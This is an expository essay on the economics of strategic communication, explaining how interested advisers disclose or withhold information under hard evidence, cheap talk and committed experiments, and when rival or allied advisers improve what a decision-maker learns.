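# Using rival informed advisers to bring out what each would leave unsaid

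## What one interested adviser reveals, and what he keeps back

The economics of strategic communication studies what a person can learn from informants who care what she does with the information. A judge learns the facts of a case from lawyers who want to win it. A minister hears about flood defences from engineers who would like to build them, and shareholders hear about a company from its managers. The *adviser* is the informed party with a stake in the decision, and the *decision-maker* is the less informed party who hears him and then acts. She knows that he has a stake, but often she can't find anyone neutral, because those who know most about flood walls, for example, tend to be the engineers who build them.

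An old remedy for an adviser who leaves things out is to hear a second adviser who wants the opposite. Whether that helps depends on what the first adviser would have left out and why, so this section begins with one adviser alone.

### Some terms

The *state* is the fact about the world that determines which action is best, such as whether the defendant is guilty or how high the river will rise. The decision-maker's *prior* is her belief about the state before she hears anything, and her *posterior* is her belief afterwards. If 30 of every 100 defendants like this one are guilty, her prior of guilt is 0.3. Suppose a test flags all 30 of the guilty and also 10 of the 70 innocent. Of the 40 people it flags, 30 are guilty, so her posterior is 0.75 if the defendant is flagged and 0 if he isn't. Her posteriors average out to her prior (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3), as they must for anyone who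 reasons correctly about probabilities, so an adviser can spread her beliefs out but can't raise their average.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. In some equilibria, the decision-maker learns nothing. For example, if an adviser talks at random and the decision-maker ignores him, neither gains by being the only one to change. The opposite extreme is *full revelation*, where she learns everything the adviser knows or could find out about the state.

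Most outcomes lie in between, so comparing them requires a definition. One source of information is *more informative* than another if every decision-maker with the same prior does at least as well with it, whatever her aims. This is called the Blackwell ordering, after the statistician David Blackwell, who proved that it holds exactly when the worse source is a garbled copy of the better one. For example, a lab report is more informative than a transcript of it by a clerk who mistypes one result in ten.

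Many sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose one test proves the innocence of half of the innocent, another proves the guilt of half of the guilty, and neither gives any information about anyone else. A judge with a prior of 0.3 who convicts only at 0.5 or above gains nothing from the first test, because the people it fails to clear are still only 46% likely to be guilty and she would have acquitted everybody anyway. She does gain from the second. An employer with the same prior who suspends anyone with more than a 10% chance of guilt gains from the first test but not the second, so neither test is more informative than the other.

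What a lone adviser reveals depends on what he can say. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, separates three cases. With *hard evidence*, the adviser can withhold information but can't fake it, so what he can claim depends on the truth. With *cheap talk*, he can say anything, whatever the truth is, with no direct penalty, and nobody can check it. With a *committed experiment*, he publicly fixes the design of a test before anyone knows the result, and the result is also public.

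### Hard evidence: why silence gives him away

Two papers from 1981 show why, under fairly clean conditions, an adviser can't profit from hiding bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He may print the number on the box or leave it off, but he may not print a false one.

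Suppose buyers first priced an unlabelled box as if it held the average number of apples, 50. Every seller with more than 50 would then label his box. The remaining unlabelled boxes would hold about 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 would label theirs too, and the average would fall to about 12. Economists call this process *unraveling*, and it stops only when every unlabelled box is empty. A vague label doesn't help a seller either. If he prints "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because he would have printed seven if he had seven.

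Grossman was struck that this happens even with a monopolist. It is fairly obvious that good sellers in a crowded market will set themselves apart from bad ones. A monopolist has no competitor to expose him, but the buyers' suspicion alone is enough to make him disclose what he knows. If the conditions hold, a rival adviser has nothing to add.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and may report or conceal any of them. The salesman can always show everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than his full data would give her. Her estimates must also be right on average, and since they are never too low, they can never be too high either. Milgrom had to rule out the useless equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman shows her, so he required her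 to act in her own interest on any report she receives, including one she did not expect.

The buyer in this result adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", taking anything missing to be as bad as it could be. That is reasonable only if she knows something is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect lets her verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the results. If there are ten and she has time for three, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows her the best three. She correctly assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst one she saw, but she doesn't learn what they are.

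A more damaging problem is that the adviser may have nothing to show. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the firm's future earnings. One explanation economists have taken from this work is that shareholders can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have any.

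Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a general formula for what a decision-maker should believe after silence in such a case. It is a weighted average of her prior, for the chance that the adviser is ignorant, and the typical concealed news, for the chance that he is hiding something. Applied to the apples, it gives a definite answer. Let every count from 0 to 100 be equally likely, and suppose one seller in four never counted and can't prove it. In equilibrium, sellers who know they have 33 apples or fewer leave the box unlabelled. That is a third of the three quarters who counted, or a quarter of all sellers. So an unlabelled box is equally likely to come from a seller who doesn't know, with 50 apples on average, or from one who is hiding a count that averages about 17:

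½ × 50 + ½ × 17 ≈ 33

Buyers treat an unlabelled box as holding about 33 apples. A seller with 34 would rather label his box and a seller with 33 would rather not, so nobody wants to change what he does. Sellers with few apples benefit because buyers can't tell them from sellers who never counted. The sellers who never counted lose out, because buyers would value their boxes at 50 if they could prove it.

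If the decision-maker has only a little doubt that the adviser is informed, he can hide only a little. For example, if one seller in a hundred hasn't counted, the others leave a box unlabelled only when it holds eight apples or fewer. So unraveling still mostly happens when its assumptions fail slightly. But the news the adviser hides is always the worst, which is what a decision-maker worried about disasters most needs to know.

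### Cheap talk: rough answers from a nearly honest man

Now suppose an engineer with no evidence to show tells a minister how much to spend on a flood wall, and she can't check what he says. The right amount is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is her whole budget, and as far as she knows every value is equally likely. The engineer knows the number, but he always wants her to spend 1/40 of her budget more than that. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between what she spends and his or her ideal amount.

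He is about as well-meaning as an interested adviser gets, and he still can't tell her the exact number. If she took his figures at face value, he would say 0.525 when the truth was 0.5. If she learned to subtract 1/40, he would add another 1/40, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports only which interval the state is in.

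When the truth sits exactly on a boundary, the engineer must be indifferent between the reports for the intervals above and below it. Otherwise he would be tempted to shade his answer, and the boundary would move. The minister responds to each report by spending the midpoint of its interval. Wolitzky works out that in this case each interval must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. Since the bias is 1/40, that difference is 0.1. Four intervals with widths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 fill the range exactly, so the breaks fall at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A fifth interval won't fit, because even if the first had no width, the other four would fill the whole range.

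The break at 0.3 is easy to check. There, the engineer would like her to spend 0.325. The report below the break leads her to spend 0.2 and the report above it leads her to spend 0.45, each 0.125 away from what he wants.

When the minister knows only that the state lies in an interval of width *w*, her average squared error is *w*²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability *w*, so the interval contributes *w*³/12 to her expected loss:

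(0.1³ + 0.2³ + 0.3³ + 0.4³) / 12 = 0.1 / 12 ≈ 0.0083

Without advice, she would spend 0.5 every time and expect to lose 1/12, or 0.083. The engineer's advice removes nine tenths of that loss, but it is more precise for small walls than for large ones. She can believe a low number because it goes against his interest, so he can give her a close estimate when he recommends a small wall. When he recommends a large one, she learns only that the answer is above 0.6.

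The engineer's advice quickly becomes less informative as the bias grows. At a bias of 1/10, only two intervals are possible, with a break at 0.3, and the expected loss is 0.031. At 1/4, the advice is useless. Even at 1/40, the four-interval equilibrium isn't guaranteed, since there are also equilibria with three intervals, two, and one, the last of which amounts to babbling. Crawford and Sobel argued for focusing on the equilibrium with the most intervals, which both parties prefer before the engineer learns the state.

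The engineer and the minister share this preference because, however much she learns, his expected loss equals hers plus a constant, the square of his bias. Her ignorance therefore hurts him on average as much as it hurts her. He would gladly commit in advance not to exaggerate, but unfortunately he has no way to do so.

An adviser who wants the same action in every state is in a worse position. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction would say whatever made one more likely, whether or not the defendant was guilty, so his words would carry no information. There is an exception when the decision-maker has more than two options. In an example Wolitzky takes from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and cares only about making a sale, and the buyer will take at most one. He can credibly tell her which good is better, because he doesn't mind which she buys, but he can't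 credibly tell her that she should buy either. With their numbers, telling her which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain.

### Committed experiments: honest results from a slanted test

The prosecutor has a better chance of winning a conviction if he can commit to reporting whatever he finds. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), he chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask the expert witness), and the law requires him to report the full outcome. He wants a conviction regardless of the facts. He and the judge both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if her posterior reaches 0.5.

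With no investigation she always acquits. With an investigation that settles the matter completely, she convicts 30% of the time. He can do better than either. His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also points to guilt for 3/7 of innocent defendants. It clears the other 4/7. For 100 defendants:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
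| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |
| Chance of guilt, given the result | 30/60 = 0.5 | 0/40 = 0 |

The judge convicts 60 people out of 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She isn't making a mistake, because each person she convicts has a 0.5 chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 of the 100 are, so the prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions.

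The investigation has done the judge no good. Without it she would have acquitted everybody and been wrong about the 30 guilty people, whereas now she wrongly convicts 30 innocent people, and in this model she minds the two errors equally. The investigation is more informative than no investigation, and a judge who convicts at a 0.4 probability of guilt would be better off with it, but the prosecutor has designed it so that this judge gains nothing.

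All of this assumes that the adviser can't hide or distort a result once he has it. Wolitzky remarks that this assumption "is often inappropriate", and that seems right. If a real prosecutor could quietly drop a test that went badly, the hard-evidence model would apply again.

### The same advisers under different rules

The engineer and the prosecutor make a useful comparison, because each can be moved into the other settings.

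| | Hard evidence he is known to hold | Cheap talk | Committed experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor who always wants a conviction | Judge convicts 30%, all of them guilty | Judge never convicts | Judge convicts 60%, half of them innocent |
| Engineer who wants 1/40 too much | Minister learns the exact figure | Minister learns one of four intervals | Minister learns the exact figure |

If the engineer has documents, the minister can assume the lowest figure they allow, so he will show her everything, just as the apple seller does. If he can commit to a test in advance, he'll choose one that reveals the exact figure, because before he knows the answer, her average error hurts him as much as it hurts her. The prosecutor reveals the most when he has proof and everyone knows he has it, but if he controls what anyone finds out, he uses that control against the judge.

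The size of an adviser's bias is a poor guide to how much he will reveal unless we know which setting he is in, because even the direction of the effect can change. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser reveals more when his aims are closer to the decision-maker's, but Kamenica and Gentzkow found that closer aims can lead him to reveal less.

### What a rival might supply

The adversarial trial rests on the hope that the defence will bring in whatever the prosecution leaves out. People have long defended a free press on the similar ground that if one newspaper buries a story, another will print it. Milgrom wrote that his persuasion games could help to answer, among other questions, how well an adversary system informs a decision-maker. Kartik and colleagues point out that economists have since published results in favour of competing advisers for hard evidence, cheap talk and committed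 experiments. But their own paper describes conditions under which an extra adviser does harm.

These results rest on different mechanisms because the decision-maker lacks something different in each case. When the prosecutor picks the investigation, the judge lacks a test that nobody ran. A defence lawyer can order one of his own, but he can't make her forget the result of the prosecutor's. When the engineer can only talk, the minister lacks precise information. A second engineer gives her another claim she can't check, and all she can do with it is compare it with the first. With hard evidence, the decision-maker lacks a document that the adviser has kept back, and a rival with a copy can show it to her. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts based their 1986 case for competing advisers on informants who share the same information. But the rival has to hold the document and be better off when the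 decision-maker sees it.

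## Choosing advisers when evidence can be hidden but not faked

Anyone putting together a panel should first ask whether one adviser would do. In Grossman's model, apple sellers tell suspicious buyers almost everything even without a rival, so an adviser's bias isn't by itself a reason to hire a second one. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; published in a journal in 1986) supports the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, but only under certain conditions. Much depends on how the decision-maker interprets evidence selected by an interested party.

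### One adviser and a sceptical reader

Suppose a machine's quality is somewhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove that it is at least some number, provided that's true. His machine is a 6, and he proves to the buyer that it is at least 6. A sceptical buyer, like Grossman's, concludes that it is exactly 6. A naive buyer concludes only that it is somewhere from 6 to 10, so she estimates its quality as 8, the middle of that range.

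The sceptical buyer values every machine correctly, while the naive buyer overvalues all but a perfect one, and overvalues the worst ones most. The naive buyer values a machine at 6 when she sees proof of "at least 2", and at 5 when the seller of a worthless machine shows her nothing.

To be sceptical in this way, the buyer has to know what the seller could have proved. If she has never heard that these machines differ in running costs, she won't notice that he left running costs out. She also has to know whether an adviser wants her to buy the machine, because she should treat an omission by the seller as bad news about it and the same omission by a competitor as good news. Milgrom and Roberts found that if she knows both things and thinks strategically, competition may be unnecessary.

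Lipman (2023) shows in *Hotelling Lectures*, a set of slides on evidence in games, that if an adviser's wishes don't depend on the state and he can prove any true fact, there is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker acts as she would with full information. In this equilibrium she treats his evidence with Milgrom's extreme scepticism, so he can do no better than prove the exact state.

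Full disclosure may not be the only equilibrium. Suppose the machine costs 4 and the buyer can only take it or leave it. The average machine is worth 5, so if sellers prove nothing, she buys. A seller whose machine is worth 9 gains nothing by proving it, since she would buy anyway, so unraveling never starts. Four times in ten she buys a machine worth less than she paid, even though her reasoning is sound. A competitor who wants her to refuse would be useful as a second adviser, because he would prove that the machine was worth less than 4 whenever it was.

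Scepticism can also draw out information when advisers can fake evidence but lose something by doing so. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies news sources that lose more from larger misstatements. A sufficiently sceptical reader gets almost full information from one source, and she can be better off than with two opposed sources, because the second adds distortions of its own. But this comparison uses one of the best outcomes possible with a single source. When Sanesi and Vaccari use the same criterion to select an equilibrium in each setting, adding an opposed source helps the reader if the two sources are symmetric or if the added source loses enough by lying.

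### When opponents can rescue a naive reader

A second seller of the same machine does not help the naive buyer, because he also proves "at least 6" and she still says 8. Even competing advisers may not help a naive listener. Suppose a naive minister is considering flood walls on the north and south banks of a river, each to be built by a different contractor. Both contractors know that neither bank needs a wall. If she sees no evidence, the minister will split her budget between two modest walls. The contractors are rivals for her money, but both do better if she doesn't learn the truth, so neither proves anything.

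She would do better to build only where somebody proves the need. Each contractor would then prove that his own wall was needed whenever it was, so she could take his silence to mean that it wasn't. She would still have to hear both, because the northern contractor has no reason to prove that the south needs a wall. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that in many settings a decision-maker needs both competing advisers and sophisticated scepticism.

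Competition can do the whole job only if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Call the decision she would take if she knew the state the right one. The exact condition is that in every state, and for every wrong decision she might take there, at least one adviser prefers the right decision to that wrong one. Suppose also that every adviser knows the state and can prove it, and that she acts correctly on a complete proof. Then she takes the right decision in every equilibrium:

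1. Suppose that in some equilibrium there is a state in which she takes a wrong decision.
2. By the condition, some adviser would prefer the right one.
3. He can prove the state. Nobody can fake evidence, so nothing the others have shown contradicts him, and she switches to the right decision.
4. He has gained by changing only his own strategy, so this was not an equilibrium after all.

With two or more advisers, there is an equilibrium in which all of them show everything, because none can keep anything from the decision-maker by holding back alone.

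The argument requires only that she understand a proof when she sees one, and it assumes nothing about what she infers from silence. She can be naive, she can be wrong about what the advisers want, and she may never have heard of running costs until someone proves what they are.

The condition holds whenever she is choosing a price and one adviser wants it higher while the other wants it lower, because any wrong price is too high or too low and one of them will object. It also holds for a yes-or-no decision on which the advisers always disagree. It fails for the contractors because the minister could choose two useless walls, which both contractors prefer to the right option.

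In the machine example, the naive buyer needs a competitor who can prove upper limits. The seller has shown her "at least 6". The competitor could show "at most 8", which would lower her estimate from 8 to 7, but he shows "at most 6" because that lowers it to 6. She now knows the figure is exactly 6, as the sceptic did, though neither adviser could have proved it alone.

Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition can help an unsophisticated decision-maker who is trying to advance the advisers' welfare, such as a manager allocating offices for the good of the staff. A decision is wrong by her standard only if at least one adviser would be better off with the right one. That adviser therefore prefers the right decision, and the same proof applies.

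Step 3 requires that an adviser can release his proof without anyone's permission. Lipman describes a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which a team of two must disclose both members' results or neither, and each member wants his own part to look good. If either can release the results alone, they are always disclosed. Suppose instead that both must agree, outsiders can't see who refused, and each part is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. Lipman's equations then imply that a member refuses whenever his own part is worth less than about 3.8, so the team discloses only 38% of the time. A panel that publishes only what its members agree on gives each member a similar veto.

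### Advisers who can prove only part of what they know

Real advisers can rarely prove everything. Lipman gives the example of a man with $20 in his pocket, who can prove that he has at least $10 by showing it but can't prove that he has no more hidden. His proof helps if he wants to look rich, but not if he wants to look poor. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023) applies the same point to several experts, who can fully reveal what they know if they can verify it in the direction of their bias. Someone choosing a panel should therefore check that each adviser can prove the kind of claim that adviser wants believed.

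Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, looked for rules that lead a decision-maker to the full truth even if she knows very little about the advisers' preferences or strategies. They found that the advisers need to be able to prove surprisingly little if she knows that they want different things.

Lipman illustrates this with two lawyers. The first wants the judge to award large damages and has no evidence. The second wants the award to be small, and he can only pick a single figure and prove that the true damages are not that figure. The first lawyer names a figure, and the judge awards it unless the second refutes it and names his own, in which case she awards his.

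Say the true damages are £60,000. If the first lawyer claims £80,000, the second proves that this is wrong and says zero, and the judge awards nothing. If the first lawyer claims £60,000, the second can't refute it, and claiming less would only reduce the award. So the first lawyer tells the truth, and the judge gets the right figure without knowing the range of possible damages. She never sees any proof, because the threat of it is enough to deter a false claim. The rule requires the lawyers to speak in turn and to have opposing interests, because a second lawyer who also wanted large damages would let the £80,000 stand.

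The result also depends on the second lawyer always being able to refute a false claim. Suppose he has no proof one time in five, the first lawyer can't tell when, and the judge keeps to her rule. A claim of £100,000 then wins the full sum one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of £20,000. Whenever the true damages are below £20,000, the first lawyer does better on average by exaggerating.

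### Who should bear the burden of proof

When advisers may truly have no evidence, the decision-maker needs a rule for cases in which nobody presents any. Lawyers call this the burden of proof. The economist Hyun Song Shin studied it in two papers in the 1990s and concluded that the side more likely to have evidence should bear more of the burden.

Suppose a judge thinks a firm is as likely to be liable for an accident as not. The firm holds the records, so it has conclusive evidence 80% of the time, whichever way that evidence points. The injured customer has it 40% of the time. Each side shows only what helps it. In 100 such cases:

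| | One side proves it | Neither side shows anything |
|---|---|---|
| Firm liable (50 cases) | 20 (customer) | 30 |
| Firm not liable (50 cases) | 40 (firm) | 10 |

When nobody shows any evidence, the firm is liable three times out of four. The judge should therefore rule against it, and she will be wrong in 10 out of 100 cases overall.

Suppose a neutral investigator replaces both sides. He reports whatever he finds, and he finds evidence 60% of the time, the average of their two rates. He leaves 40 cases open, split evenly, so the judge gets 20 wrong. Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017), in *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, report that Shin made this kind of comparison in 1998 and showed that two opposed experts may reveal more than one unbiased expert. Here, the judge learns nothing from the investigator's silence but a good deal from the firm's.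 To match the two opponents, he would have to find evidence as often as the firm does. Their advantage disappears if each side has evidence 60% of the time, because the judge then learns nothing from their silence either.

### When two allies beat two opponents

A decision-maker who can learn from advisers' silence might want the advisers whose silence is most informative. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013) found in *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence* that the best panel may consist of advisers who all want the same thing.

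Their later paper with Goltsman uses environmental regulation as its example. Suppose the right level of regulation is anywhere from 0 (none) to 1 (the strictest), with every level equally likely, and the minister's loss is the square of her error. Each expert knows the right level with probability ½, independently of the other. An expert who knows it can prove it or pretend not to know. Industry experts always want 0 and environmental experts always want 1.

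Suppose the minister consults one industry expert and one environmental expert, and chooses 0.5 if neither reports. The industry expert will then report any level he knows to be below 0.5, and the environmental expert any level he knows to be above it. Exactly one expert is willing to report each level, and he knows it half the time, so the minister learns the truth half the time and otherwise learns nothing. Her expected loss is half of 1/12, or about 0.042.

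Now take two industry experts. Neither will report a level above whatever she does by default, but both will report anything below it, so she learns a low level unless both are ignorant. Silence now suggests that the right level is high, and she raises her default to allow for that. If *k* is the chance that both experts are ignorant and *y* is her default, her expected loss is

*k* × *y*³/3 + (1 − *y*)³/3

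The first term is her loss from low levels that neither expert knew, and the second is her loss from high levels that neither would report. The total loss is smallest at *y* = 1/(1 + √*k*), which is also her equilibrium default. With independent experts, *k* is ¼, so her default is ⅔ and her loss is 1/27, or about 0.037.

She still learns the exact truth only half the time (¾ of the time when the level is below ⅔, and never above it). The gain comes in the other half, when both industry experts say nothing. There is then a two-thirds chance that the right level is above ⅔, so her guess is better than it would be after silence from opponents. Bhattacharya and colleagues proved that allies are better than opponents in this way at every level of expert quality, provided the experts are independent, the prior has a common shape such as flat or normal, and large errors aren't penalized too heavily,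 a condition that squared loss meets.

The advantage also grows with the size of the panel. With four such experts, the minister's loss is about 0.013 if all are on the same side and 0.021 if they split two against two.

This is a real objection to the rule "pick opponents", but it depends heavily on the experts being independent. If the two industry experts always know the same things, the second adds nothing. The same formulas give the minister's expected loss in three situations:

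| Panel | Independent experts, sceptical minister | Experts who know the same things, sceptical minister | Independent experts, minister who ignores silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One industry expert | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Two opponents | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Two industry experts | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.052 |

In the last column, the minister chooses 0.5 after silence, whoever is on the panel. That happens to be correct with opponents but is too low with two industry experts, who exploit it by hiding everything above 0.5. So opponents again protect a naive decision-maker, even though here they are often uninformed.

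A small correlation between one expert's being informed and the other's is enough to make rivals the better panel. The threshold is about 0.2, where if one expert is ignorant, the other is about 60% likely to be ignorant too, instead of 50%. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that two industry lobbyists may use similar arguments and draw on similar networks, which would raise the correlation. Transparency rules that make panel members share their documents also raise it, whatever the members' views. Two allies with quite separate sources would be a good panel, but they may be hard to find.

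The minister's worst mistakes are also larger with allies. If the right level is close to 0 and both industry experts are ignorant, she is off by about ⅔, whereas with opponents she is never off by more than ½. In an example from Bhattacharya and colleagues where the loss rises very steeply for large errors, opponents do slightly better (1.06 against 1.07). Opponents are also better if the minister is already fairly sure that the right level is near the middle, since silence from allies then barely changes her view.

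Bhattacharya and Mukherjee find that the minister should prefer extremists for both kinds of panel. Suppose the default is 0.5 and an expert's ideal level is 0.4. He will report the truth only if it lies between 0.3 and 0.5, because he likes any other level less than the default. An expert who wants 0 will report anything from 0 to 0.5. The moderate hides levels that are too low for him as well as those that are too high, while the extremist hides only those that are too high. With cheap talk, by contrast, the minister wanted an engineer whose aims were close to her own.

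I would still start with opponents unless good evidence showed that the allies had separate sources and that the decision-maker knew how to interpret their silence.

Opposing experts are the safer choice when experts can also decide what to investigate. In *Expert Panels with Selective Investigation*, Gong and Yang (2022) let each expert choose which aspects of a question to study. They found that like-minded panels investigate lopsidedly and that diverse panels do better in most circumstances.

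## Letting rival advisers choose what to investigate

The lone prosecutor got 60 of 100 defendants convicted, only 30 of them guilty, because nobody else could choose what to investigate. The obvious remedy is to let a defence lawyer order tests too. Suppose both lawyers commit to their tests at the same time and the judge sees every result, so each lawyer can only add to what the judge knows.

### Prosecutor against defence

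In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) give the prosecutor an opponent, a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal. On his own, the defence lawyer would order no tests, because the judge acquits everybody if she learns nothing. But the prosecutor's investigation leaves 60 people with a 0.5 chance of guilt, just enough to convict. If the defence lawyer adds a test that proves the guilt of one of the 30 guilty people, the judge convicts that person but acquits the other 59, whose chance of guilt has fallen to 29/59, or about 0.49.

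The prosecutor can do the reverse by adding a test that clears one of the innocent people. That leaves 29 guilty and 29 innocent, and the judge convicts all 58. Each step like this settles one more case, and the steps continue until no case is in doubt.

The lawyers don't really take turns, but we can use the argument to find which of the judge's beliefs can survive in equilibrium. If she would convict a group of people without being certain, the defence lawyer gains by splitting it into some who are proved guilty and a remainder whose probability of guilt is just below 0.5. If she would acquit a group without being certain, the prosecutor gains by splitting it into some who are proved innocent and a remainder whose probability of guilt is exactly 0.5. Only when she is certain of guilt or innocence can neither lawyer gain from a further split. The judge therefore learns the truth in every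 equilibrium, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to 30%, with only guilty people convicted.

Gentzkow and Kamenica turn this into a general test for equilibrium when two or more advisers can run any experiment they like. A set of beliefs the decision-maker could end up with is an equilibrium outcome exactly when no adviser would gain by running a further experiment at any of those beliefs. They also show that the outcomes stay the same if each adviser sees his results privately and can withhold but not fake them, provided the decision-maker knows which experiments he ran.

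The same test can be applied when the lawyers agree about something. In one variation, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the judge should convict him only if the CIA got the confession legally rather than by torture. Terrorist groups could use information about how the CIA got it to train their members, and both lawyers want to prevent that. If the prior is again 0.3 and the lawyers give this harm a weight of 16, compared with 1 for the verdict, there is an equilibrium in which the judge's belief always ends up at 0.25 or 0.75. She convicts 10% of the time, and her verdict is wrong 25% of the time. She would be wrong 30% of the time with the prosecutor alone or with no tests, so the second lawyer helps, but less than he did before.

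An example about advertising has a similar result. Either both firms' products are good, both are bad, or only the second firm's is good. The consumer always learns whether only the second firm's is good, because the firms disagree about whether she should believe that. Otherwise, she may never learn whether both products are good or both are bad, because both firms want her to think they are good.

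### Two firms that can test only their own drugs

The lawyers could investigate anything. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show how much depends on that. Two companies each make a drug, and each drug has a 0.2 chance of working well for any given patient, independently of the other. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better for them. The other half are pickier, and buy the better-looking drug only if it has more than a 0.5 chance of working well. Each firm can either test nothing or run a test that tells every patient whether its own drug works for them. The table gives the share of all patients who buy from each firm, with firm 1 first:

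| | Firm 2 tests nothing | Firm 2 tests its drug |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 tests nothing | .25, .25 | .40, .20 |
| Firm 1 tests its drug | .20, .40 | .34, .34 |

If neither firm tests, the picky patients buy nothing and the others split evenly between the firms. If only firm 2 tests, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works, picky or not. The rest learn that firm 2's drug doesn't work for them, so the less picky among them, who are 40% of all patients, buy from firm 1. If both test, the less picky half of patients again splits evenly, and the firms also share the 18% of all patients who are picky and have found a drug that works.

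Firm 1 sells more by testing nothing, whatever firm 2 does. If firm 2 doesn't test, firm 1 sells to 25% of patients without testing and 20% with it. If firm 2 tests, the figures are 40% and 34%. The same is true for firm 2, so neither firm tests and patients learn nothing. If the firms colluded to maximize their total sales, they would test both drugs and sell to 68% of patients instead of 50%, so blocking a merger between them would leave patients worse informed.

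Now each firm has the same aims as before but can also test its rival's drug. Starting from no tests, firm 1 can raise its sales from .25 to .40 by testing firm 2's drug. Firm 2 is then left with .20, which it can raise to .34 by testing firm 1's drug. Full revelation is an equilibrium, and the only one in which the firms don't randomize.

### When competition can't do worse than collusion

Gentzkow and Kamenica found the exact condition that separates the two versions of the drug example. They call a situation *Blackwell-connected* if any one adviser, whatever the others are testing, can add tests of his own to reach any more informative outcome the whole group could have produced. If this holds, collusion never gives the decision-maker more information than competition does, whatever the advisers want, but if it doesn't, collusion gives her more for some adviser preferences.

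To prove the first half, suppose the advisers are in an equilibrium, and that colluding would have been more informative.

1. Collusion maximizes the advisers' total payoff, so at least one of them would be better off with the collusive outcome than with the equilibrium.
2. The other advisers' tests reveal no more than the equilibrium does, and so less than collusion would.
3. By the condition, this adviser can add tests that turn the others' results into exactly the collusive outcome.
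4. He would gain by doing so, which means that it wasn't an equilibrium.

In slides on the result, Gentzkow and Kamenica compare it to a game in which each player picks a whole number from zero up and cares only about the total. Any player can raise the total but nobody can lower what the others have chosen, so the total can end up higher than the group would like, but not lower.

For the second half, suppose one adviser can't reach a certain more informative outcome by himself. He wants that outcome most, ranks adding nothing second, and the other advisers don't care what happens. If the advisers colluded, they would produce the outcome he wants, but without collusion there is an equilibrium in which he adds nothing and the others don't help. These preferences are rather artificial. Gentzkow and Kamenica left open whether a weaker condition would be enough if advisers cared only about the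 decision-maker's action and the true state.

The condition holds if every adviser can repeat the same trial as often as he likes, or if all of them can choose which facts to release from a common file. It fails if each can investigate only his own product, and it can also fail if budgets are limited. Suppose one food firm uses genetically modified ingredients and wants as much evidence as possible about their safety, while its competitor wants none. If the first firm can pay for unlimited research, it settles the question by itself. If each firm can afford only a fixed amount, the first spends all of it and the second spends nothing. If the firms colluded, both would spend the full amount, because the first gains more from the evidence than the second loses.

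Even the ability of each adviser to reveal everything isn't enough, because an adviser may still be unable to add only as much as they want to a rival's evidence. For example, if the smallest possible study has two trials, an adviser who wants three in total can't add just one to a rival's two.

Someone designing a panel can sometimes change the rules so that the condition holds. In another of the paper's examples, two news outlets cover a breaking story, and each can either publish at once from public information or check the facts first. Good reporters check faster, so an outlet that checks shows readers how good its reporters are. Most reporters aren't good, so checking tends to hurt an outlet's reputation, and if the outlets don't care enough about accuracy, both publish at once. An embargo on early reports removes this penalty for checking. If each outlet can also report what the other's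 reporters found, the condition holds, and competition can't leave readers with less information than collusion would.

Competition isn't always harmful when the condition fails. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, study advisers who compete for a decision-maker's business and can each reveal only the quality of their own proposals. Each adviser reveals more as the number of advisers grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit as that number goes to infinity.

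### What the guarantee leaves out

By the theorem, collusion can't be more informative than competition. This doesn't mean that competition must be more informative, because many sources of information can't be ranked. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition leaves the decision-maker much worse off.

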